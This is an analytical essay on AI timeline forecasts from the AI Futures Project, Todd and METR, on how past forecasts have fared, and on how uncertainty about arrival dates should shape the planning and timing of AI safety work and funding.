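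Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, has moved his forecast for AGI earlier five times in a row. The project lists his medians as 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2035 in mid-2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. Four years passing without AGI should by itself have pushed the date later. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people who believe in them are more likely to go into AI safety. He moved his median ten years earlier in 2022 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. The run of changes suggests that he reacted too slowly at first, but it doesn't prove it, because a careful forecaster can be surprised five times in the same direction, especially if the surprises share a cause.

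### The AI Futures Project's forecasts to August 2026

The group has forecast dates for several thresholds, and the dates make sense only if we distinguish the thresholds. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is AI good enough at writing software that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The group's 2025 forecasts used a slightly harder coding threshold, the superhuman coder, which can do anything the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The superhuman AI researcher threshold became prominent in November 2026.

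| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

All these dates are medians. The April 2026 figures for AGI come from subtracting the year and a half by which the group said its estimates had moved.

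Kokotajlo's older forecasts are easy to confuse because they use different thresholds. In early 2020 his median for AGI was around 2050, inferred from a 40% chance by 2040. By November of that year he gave a 50% chance that "the point of no return", which could come before AGI, would arrive by 2030. Some of that 20-year drop may reflect the different threshold. His AGI median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025.

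During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later, by two to four years. Nine months without AGI can't explain much of that change. Kokotajlo said in November that things were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but much of the change came from rebuilding the model. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements made since April had added roughly three to five years to the group's median for full coding automation, mainly by better modeling how AI automates AI research. Lifland had also moved his forecast later by two years in July, partly because the group corrected errors in the old model.

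He had partly allowed for this. In April 2025 the old model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he published a median of 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or incomplete.

Evidence from the first months of 2026 reversed the direction of the revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecast for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier because METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, new models had continued the faster trend, and coding agents had become far more useful and popular. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. That second change shortens the forecast by about 1.6 doublings, or six months, but it rests on his judgement of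 where the threshold lies, which measurements of progress cannot confirm.

FutureSearch, an outside team that had worked on *AI 2027*'s timelines, changed its forecast less. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moves its date for the superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031, after expecting delays from research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government. The update also plots Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 2026 medians as forecasts of the superhuman coder, but they were for the automated coder. Because the automated coder is a slightly easier threshold to reach, the two forecasters had moved even further in 2025 than the chart shows.

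In August 2026 the group changed its method again. Nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, so the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies mostly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

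The result depends heavily on the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or spring 2029.

Time horizons and company revenue led to similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed. That agreement deserves less weight than he gave it, because one person chose the inputs for all three. That person chose them without working out the results first, but the group concedes that its existing views may have influenced the choices.

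Until the August update, the group hadn't made clear whether its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, and some members had assumed there would be none. From that update on, every forecast assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. We therefore can't attribute the small shift between April and August purely to changed views about the technology.

### The November 2026 update

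In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median was about 2030. On 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, both expected one in 2027. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, which put the world five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

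The group responded to the surprise by filtering the model's simulations. The model draws its uncertain inputs at random, simulates a history of AI progress from them, and repeats this many times. The group left the inputs and their probabilities unchanged, discarded the histories that didn't match METR's estimate, and based the forecast on the rest. The median date for the superhuman AI researcher in those histories is February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the histories that met both conditions.

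They also ran several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| AI's contribution per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
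| Trend in how productive staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

On this basis, all the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they see a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The methods give fairly similar results, but they draw on much the same evidence, most of it from one company.

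Filtering is a sound way to learn from an observation if the observation is certain and the model is right. Neither condition holds here.

METR's own range for Anthropic's pace is wide enough for AI's contribution to be as low as 1.2, which wouldn't have surprised the model much. METR also warned, as Infobae reports, that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because it measures easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025, the baseline for the comparison, may have been unusually slow. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to publish such an estimate if the true speed-up had reached 1.7 as if it hadn't. A model that gave 4% to a speed-up that large should then raise it to

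(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96) = 29%

If we discard every history that doesn't match, we are treating the 29% as 100%. To bring the odds to even, METR's estimate would have to be 24 times as likely in the initially less probable case as in the other.

The 4% may have been far too low to begin with, in which case the model is wrong and histories drawn from it are a doubtful guide to the next year. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model, and thought a speed-up of 1.7 had a 4% chance if the model was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Once she accepts that the speed-up is real, her confidence in the model falls to 44%. If she puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 at 90% based on the filtered histories, and at 30% based on her other ideas about AI progress, her overall figure is 57%. These inputs are invented, but with any reasonable ones, the surprise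 brings the median forward and leaves the curve much wider than the filtered model implies.

Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but reached no strong conclusions. That makes a wide distribution more appropriate, because an unexplained error could recur in either direction. In August, they had mostly treated unknown errors as a reason for later dates, so Lifland moved his forecast later and Brendan Halstead cut the model's chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Three months later, the largest error turned out to be a reason for earlier dates.

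The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are taking it too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility. The distinction matters because people who hear "probably 2027" may stop thinking about 2029. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. If nobody deliberately slows down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. His estimates are close to the AI Futures Project's.

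Mowshowitz also thinks most of the surprise was avoidable. He points out that six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In Mowshowitz's view, people who made large revisions in November were correcting a failure to revise earlier. Independent confirmation of a company's claim about itself is evidence, so some revision in November was right. But by the rule about foreseeable revisions, someone who thought the claim as likely true as false should have made about half the revision in September.

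A single result above the trend is a weaker reason to shift the distribution. When Claude Mythos Preview scored unusually well in the spring, Todd listed several possible explanations. Progress would return to the old trend if Anthropic had been catching up after lagging behind, or had spent an unusually large amount of computing power on one model. The faster pace would last if AI had been learning general skills for long tasks, or making researchers much more productive. One model's result fits all of these explanations, but Anthropic's later unreleased models kept up the faster pace, which counts against the first two.

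### The record of past forecasts

Other forecasters, like the AI Futures Project, expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and himself against actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

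| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
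| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were well above most other people's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%, rather than from 10% to 12%.

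The scoring is a little unfair to the pessimists because Todd did it in October. By then, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but one that will prove too high would still look undecided. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue by December may prove too high. The misses also share a cause, the faster trend, so five of them are weaker evidence than five independent mistakes.

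Other forecasters did well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median survey forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Respondents were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, but too low by about 12 points on simple computer tasks and by 20 on Cybench, which tests hacking. They predicted the FrontierMath result more accurately than Todd did, so good short-range forecasting was possible, even if many well-informed people didn't manage it.

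The widest miss concerns unsolved mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years. If the proof holds, AI did in less than two years what the median researcher expected to take three decades. Todd had given it a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

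If the proof is sound, the miss is too large to attribute to ordinary bad luck, even though a median of 2054 doesn't rule out 2026 and Todd singled out this question after seeing the result. The miss also makes the survey's other distant dates less credible, since the same people gave them with the same short time to think.

Company leaders were the main group to err in the other direction. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen. He considers that a fairly good record, but some of their dates were wrong by a factor of three. Vaguer predictions are harder to score. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction specific enough to be proved false. The writer credits the company for predicting anything, wishes it had also named intermediate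 milestones, and thinks the prediction is unlikely to come true.

Detailed stories about the future are even harder to grade. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing the next five years of AI, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it remarkably accurate. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, was helping Kokotajlo with the AI 2027 scenario at the time. He does note that American limits on chip exports to China and AI's first victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than Kokotajlo had written, and that a wave of AI propaganda never came.

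The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* finds that reality has moved at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. Revenue has outpaced the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the Chinese government has not consolidated its AI projects as the scenario described, and a survey showed no growth in public concern about AI. These grades are self-assigned, and they depend on which predictions are counted. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the scenario dramatically overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete in real research.

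### From next year's scores to distant dates

Nobody has a tested record of forecasting AGI decades ahead, because AGI hasn't arrived and neither have most of the forecast dates. The closest substitute is a long-range model whose inputs we can compare with events. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the computing power AGI would need from comparisons with biology, and her model, Bio Anchors, gave a median of 2053. Tom Davidson's 2023 version allowed for AI speeding up its own development and gave 2043. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even 2043 now looks late, although Cotra's guesses about the computing required, the strangest part of the model, fit events so far. A forecaster can apparently be roughly right about the hard question of how much computing AGI needs and still miss the date by a decade or more.

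Predicting next year's benchmarks accurately shows that a forecaster understands the current trend, but it tells her about 2060 only if her long-run hypotheses predict different scores next year. Suppose that in January 2027 the imaginary forecaster sees a run of strong results that were twice as likely if current methods suffice as under either of her other hypotheses. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2030 rises from 27% to 35%, and her probability of no arrival before 2100 falls from 21% to 15%. If the results were equally likely under all three hypotheses, neither probability changes, however well she predicted them. Someone who believes that AI can master every checkable test without being able to form its own concepts would also have expected the high scores.

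Forecasts of AI's effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd and most of the forecasters he scored expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. The same people expected AI's progress in mathematics to come years later than it did. Their record is a reason to move forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, but much less of a reason to do the same for economic change, because it includes no case where the economy changed sooner than they expected.

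## What a plan is worth when the arrival date is unknown

A forecaster who has settled on a wide distribution still has to choose what to work on. The usual method is to calculate each plan's expected value. For every possible arrival date, she multiplies the probability of that date by what the plan would achieve if AI arrived then, and adds up the results:

V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Here p is the probability that AI arrives on a given date or in a given period, and v is what the plan achieves if it does. "Never" counts as one of the dates.

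The next table does this for the imaginary forecaster with three hypotheses. The four plans are invented, and each has a score out of 100 for each period.

| Plan | Arrival by end of 2030 (27%) | 2031–2050 (35%) | After 2050, or never (38%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built for 2027 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 34 |
| Built for 2039 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 46 |
| Built for 2109 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 45 |
| General | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 |

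Her most likely single year is 2027, her median is 2039 and her mean is 2109. If she chooses the plan that does best on any one of those dates, she will choose one of the first three. The general plan is only second best in every period, but it has the highest expected value. I chose the scores to produce this result. If the general plan scored 40 in every period, the plan built for the median would win. She can't tell which case she is in by looking at a single date.

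Planning for the mean date works only when every extra year before arrival adds the same amount to what a plan achieves, because the expected value then depends only on the mean. Hardly any plan is like that, because most achievements level off. The change to "very far off" raised her mean wait from 82 years to 215, but it moves none of the four expected values by as much as a point.

Ord makes the same argument about Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve. Someone who planned only for the next US presidential term, the most likely one for arrival, would ignore the 28% chance of arrival in the current term, when the world is least prepared. They would also give up whatever a later arrival made possible.

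### Lead time

Many projects achieve nothing until they are finished. If a project takes L years and is worth v once complete, its expected value is

V = v × S(L)

where S(L) is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then. The table compares the imaginary forecaster with someone who has the same median but assumes a constant hazard of 5.5% a year. "Must be" shows how good the project has to be, compared with one that pays off at once, to be worth the same.

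| Time to pay off | Three hypotheses: value kept | Must be | Constant hazard: value kept | Must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 84% | 1.2 times as good | 90% | 1.1 times as good |
| 5 years | 69% | 1.5 | 76% | 1.3 |
| 10 years | 54% | 1.8 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 42% | 2.4 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 40 years | 30% | 3.4 | 11% | 9.0 |

A wide distribution of arrival dates counts heavily against projects that take a few years but surprisingly little against very long ones. Stretching a project from 20 years to 40 multiplies the payoff it needs to be worthwhile by 1.4 for the imaginary forecaster and by 3 for the other one.

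In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that after his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought there was no time to write another. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then give people a year or more to absorb it. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so another book would keep about 80% of the value he would otherwise expect. He now thinks the argument against writing it was much weaker than it had seemed.

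Other people's forecasts reduce the value of long projects more. Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and wrote the main reply to Ord's essay, gives full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. If that automation is the deadline, a five-year project keeps half its value and must be twice as good as an immediate one. On Kokotajlo's January forecast, a project started that month and finished in January 2033 would keep 37% of its value, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good, and one finished in January 2037 about 4 times as good. His later forecasts would raise both multiples.

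Whether factors like these change a decision depends on how much the options differ in value before timelines are considered. Ord says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than the second best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. His examples include founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a PhD and rising through a government department.

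One of Ord's examples is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to ask people to donate part of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord thinks they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. Another example is AI governance. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by the term, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord picked these cases knowing that they had succeeded, and someone choosing today has to use the average over all attempts, including the organisations that never grew. The argument still holds if the chance of a thousandfold success is 1%, because that chance is worth ten times as much as a sure success of ordinary size, and more than five times as much after the ten-year discount in the table. It fails if the chance is closer to 1 in 1,000.

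### Leverage

The lead-time calculation treats a finished project as equally useful whenever AI arrives. A unit of effort may in fact change the outcome more for some arrival dates than for others, and this difference is called leverage. Suppose effort counts k times as much if AI arrives by the end of 2030 as it does if AI arrives later, and write F for the probability of the early arrival. The early dates' share of the total weight is then

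kF / (kF + 1 − F)

The imaginary forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2030 a probability of F = 27%. If k is 3, that possibility still carries just over half the weight in her decisions. It would carry exactly half if k were (1 − F)/F, which is about 2.7 for her.

The break-even factor varies widely between forecasters. Someone at the cautious end of the earlier estimates, with a 4% chance of transformative AI by 2030, would need effort aimed at early dates to count 24 times as much as effort aimed at later ones. At 21%, the factor is 3.8. At 57%, the early dates carry more than half the weight even if effort there counts for slightly less. People who argue about whether to focus on the next few years may therefore agree about leverage and disagree only about F, the probability of early arrival.

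Greenblatt agrees with Ord that the distribution should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines, largely because he thinks their work would have more effect there. Few people are working on the problem yet, so each additional person makes more of a difference. The world will also have changed less by the time AI arrives, which makes it easier to choose the right work. He thinks early arrival is more dangerous too, and that most efforts to reduce risk achieve more when the risk is higher. He also expects people to think more clearly about something near and concrete.

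Ord accepts the first of these, saying that neglect today can matter more than the chance that a project finishes too late. The argument from danger is less secure, and Greenblatt half concedes this when he says that it depends on one's views about risk. If AI arrives so soon that almost nothing could make it safe, extra effort achieves very little. It does more good in a moderately dangerous situation than in a safe or hopeless one.

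Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. This difference can matter as much as leverage. Suppose the imaginary forecaster compares an early project with a late one that has no value if AI arrives before 2031. If each is equally valuable in the period it is aimed at, the early project is the better choice as long as it keeps at least 63% of its value when AI arrives after 2030. If effort counts twice as much when AI arrives before 2031, the early project needs to keep only 27%.

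A reader of Greenblatt's reply doubted that such work does little harm if AI comes late. The reader pointed out that AI companies have justified advancing the technology by saying that it may be coming soon anyway and that they should be at the front when it does. A plan like that might have a negative v for late dates, and it would need a lot of leverage at other dates to make up for it.

The case for planning for later dates starts with growth. Money earns interest, researchers train other researchers, and a field that doubles every few years can do far more in 2040 than its founders can today. Political conditions may also improve. Ord suggests that by 2035, different companies might lead AI after a financial bubble has burst, China's chip industry might have had 13 years to adapt to American export controls, and AI might have caused double-digit unemployment. Regulation that no government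 would consider now could be popular then. He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the governments and companies. He also thinks they should spend less time on daily news about which company is ahead.

All this change creates opportunities in the 2030s, but it also makes it harder to know in 2026 how to prepare for them. That difficulty is part of Greenblatt's case for focusing on the near term.

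### How much the future is worth on each date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, adds a factor that both sides had mostly left out, which is how well the future is likely to go if AI does not take over. The value of an effort to prevent a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without one.

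Taylor and MacAskill compare full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they estimate the chance that civilisation avoids each of four failures: extreme concentration of power, some other catastrophe, leadership by people with poor values, and a failure to reflect and cooperate well afterwards. They then multiply the four chances together.

| Value of the future if AI doesn't take over | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
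|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of three to five about how well things will go, but both expect the best outcome if the transition comes in 2035. They think a very fast transition in 2027 would make it easier for a handful of people to seize power. By 2045 they see a larger chance that China leads, which they expect would also raise the risk of such a seizure. On Taylor's estimates, focusing on 2027 rather than 2035 makes sense only if it would reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more. On MacAskill's, it would have to reduce the risk by at least 54% more.

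These ratios are large enough to change the imaginary forecaster's priorities. Suppose her factor of 3 referred only to how much she could reduce the risk, and that the comparison between 2027 and 2035 roughly holds for dates before and after the end of 2030. Dividing 3 by 1.29 or 1.54 gives a leverage of 2.3 or 1.9, both below her break-even of 2.7. The early dates' share of the weight falls from 52% to 46% or 42%.

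The note recommends planning for different dates depending on who is planning. It advises researchers and policy specialists who already know the field and can start today to focus on the early dates, when skilled people are scarcer than money. It advises funders to focus on dates nearer 2035, because they can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years, and because a slower transition might let them pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. It suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, tentatively plan for dates like 2045, because an AI takeover that would waste their work is less likely in those scenarios.

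I don't put much weight on the numbers, and neither does Forethought. Taylor and MacAskill say they might easily have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on another day. The arithmetic also seems to be slightly off, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The extra factor is harder to dismiss, because it belongs in the calculation whatever its size.

### Models of when to work and spend

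Economists and philosophers modelled these choices before the current debate, when most of them expected AI later. In 2014 Ord considered when to do different kinds of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness, is that the further off a danger is, the more likely early work is to address the wrong risk, the wrong part of it, or something others would have solved anyway. He thought specific research done then could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

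Other kinds of work are better done early. Changing a movement's direction, acquiring lasting skills and recruiting people could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done right away, and an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in stages that can't overlap, which favours an early start, although Ord was least sure of this and knew of business examples that suggested a head start of only a couple of years. He advised spending about a decade mostly on growth and direction, then turning to specific risks.

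He assumed, based on a survey of 174 experts, that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. The decade he had in mind is over. He also added a note to the essay crediting his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt with an argument for early research that the essay had missed.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turns that argument into a model. It compares AI arriving "soon", within 20 years, with AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. Since nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, he assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work done. The slope of ln(x) is 1/x, so an extra year of work is worth ten times as much when it joins a total that is ten times smaller. The value of work on the early case relative to the late one is then

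(p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon)

where p is the probability of each case, n is how well people can aim today's work at it, and r is the total work that will have gone into it by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for their guesses. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though the researchers thought it only about a fifth as likely.

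This assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work. His second model instead assumes that a field grows exponentially from its current size, so making it 1% larger today leaves it 1% larger forever. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same on any date, so the value of work now depends on how much has already been done and no longer on how much will be done in future. Adding 1% to a small field takes less work than adding 1% to a large one. The median guess was that the late case had received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or about two thirds.

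Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two results, and he mainly concludes that neither case is worth orders of magnitude more than the other. His colleagues' guesses for r_later / r_soon ranged from 1.4 to 30, and varying that ratio alone over this range moves the first result from about 0.5 to 10.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. The imaginary forecaster gives 58% to arrival within 20 years and 20% to the next 50, a ratio of 2.9 instead of 0.22. If we keep the other medians, which are surely out of date as well, the first model gives 43 and the second 8.6, so both now favour the early case. But "soon" here covers everything up to the end of 2046, so these results can't settle whether someone deciding today should prepare for 2028 or 2040.

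In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) imagine a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year the funder can save the money, spend it on research, or use it to gain influence over AI developers. Savings grow by 20% a year at first. Doubling a year's research spending produces only about 1.23 times as much progress. Influence loses half its strength in under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

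Research and influence combine into a single quantity, preparedness, written P below. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well follows an S-shaped curve:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(P − P₀)))

The constants l and P₀ express how hard the problem is. A computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the largest value of

U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt

This is the expected-value sum from the start of the section, with a continuous range of dates and a discount rate d of 2% a year to allow for other catastrophes. The table shows the average share of its capital the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

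| Making AGI go well is | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

For the hard cases, Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places. Actual spending at the time was at most 3%. Because the curve is S-shaped, the effect of difficulty on how fast to spend depends on when AGI arrives. If the problem is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend quickly to have any effect. If AGI is far off, early spending on a hard problem would leave the funder on the flat part of the curve, so it does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

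Choosing the best spending schedule matters most if AI comes early. Compared with spending 4% every year, it raises U by almost 40% in the easy and medium cases with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes only five. He based the 20% growth rate on an estimate that donors sympathetic to this work had about $32 billion, but more than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed less than three weeks after the report came out. Without his money, growth since 2015 would have been about 6% a year. Cook and Corlouer had tested slower growth and found that it lowers the best spending rate, though it stays above actual spending. The model also leaves out safety research that other people pay for, and Cook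 and Corlouer consider this its biggest weakness for anyone who expects AGI late.

A month after publication, Cook reran the model with ranges instead of single values for nearly all the inputs. The best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results used few random samples, but the rates that work best across many assumptions were still far below the 35% that suits one particular combination.

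In a simpler model from the Effective Altruism Forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even when AGI is expected very soon. The post says the model isn't correct, but treats it as some support for spending faster when timelines are shorter. Both models point in that direction, but their recommended rates differ by up to a factor of seven.

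One reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought its 2% discount rate was much too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI. The reader was also puzzled by a second version of the model, in which a movement builds up people and skills and then uses them up in a final burst of work. The best time for the burst came after the most likely date for AGI, and the reader wondered whether this meant the model was absurd.

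A simpler case shows why this isn't absurd. Suppose resources grow at a rate g and do good only if people use them before AI arrives. Waiting one more year gains about g and loses about h, the hazard rate, so waiting is better as long as g is larger than h. The imaginary forecaster's hazard is 9.3% in January 2027 and falls after that. A movement that grows by 15% a year should therefore keep growing, even though 2027 is the year she thinks AI is most likely to arrive. Under this rule it should wait forever, because her hazard never rises again. The rule fails in practice because growth slows and the last million dollars spent in a year buys less than the first. Cook and Corlouer had to guess both of these inputs.

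### Why the formula doesn't settle the matter

Ord thinks it would be a serious mistake for a government to wait until the date becomes clearer, because the uncertainty is unlikely to go away until AI is almost here, when only hasty and blunt measures will be left. He also warns ministers against choosing whichever credible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't, just because some experts think it won't.

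The imaginary forecaster can still gain from better information, and she can calculate how much. Suppose she can do only one of two projects and can't switch later. The first takes effect at once and is worth 1. The second takes ten years and is worth 1.5 if she finishes it before AI arrives. She gives that a 54% chance, so the second project's expected value is about 0.82 and she should choose the first. If she could learn now which of her three hypotheses is true, she would choose the second project under "something is missing" and "very far off", and her expected value would rise from 1 to 1.14. If she had to wait a year for the answer, her expected value would be 1.05, because AI might arrive in the meantime. If she had to wait two years, it would be 0.98, so she would do better to start the first project now.

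That assumes complete certainty at the end of the wait, which evidence from 2027 or 2028 is unlikely to give her. Waiting looks better when she can start the long project and drop it later, as a PhD student can, and worse when opportunities disappear for reasons other than AI's arrival. *we need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal on LessWrong, argues that a dollar spent that year can buy things that a dollar spent in 2028 can't, partly because political opportunities are disappearing. On the imaginary forecaster's curve, the chance of AI arriving during a two-year wait accounts for a loss of only 16%. A much higher discount rate therefore has to come from those disappearing opportunities, which donors would need to judge case by case.

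Leverage causes a different problem because nobody can observe it. The formula uses only its average, so a forecaster who is sure that early effort matters 3 times as much as later effort gets the same answer as one who sees a 90% chance that it matters equally and a 10% chance that it matters 21 times as much. For the second forecaster, most of the case for early work rests on a guess she thinks is probably wrong. She may be right to follow it, but a small change in that guess would reverse her decision. Some planners prefer methods that avoid precise probabilities for this reason.

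People who warn about an early date also risk their credibility if it passes. Ord expects some loss of credibility in 2027 because of the publicity around *AI 2027*. He fears that by 2035 the public might consider the whole idea of risk from AI discredited. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that when something with a 1% chance of happening doesn't happen, people looking back will usually conclude that the chance was practically zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on work that will probably look like a waste.

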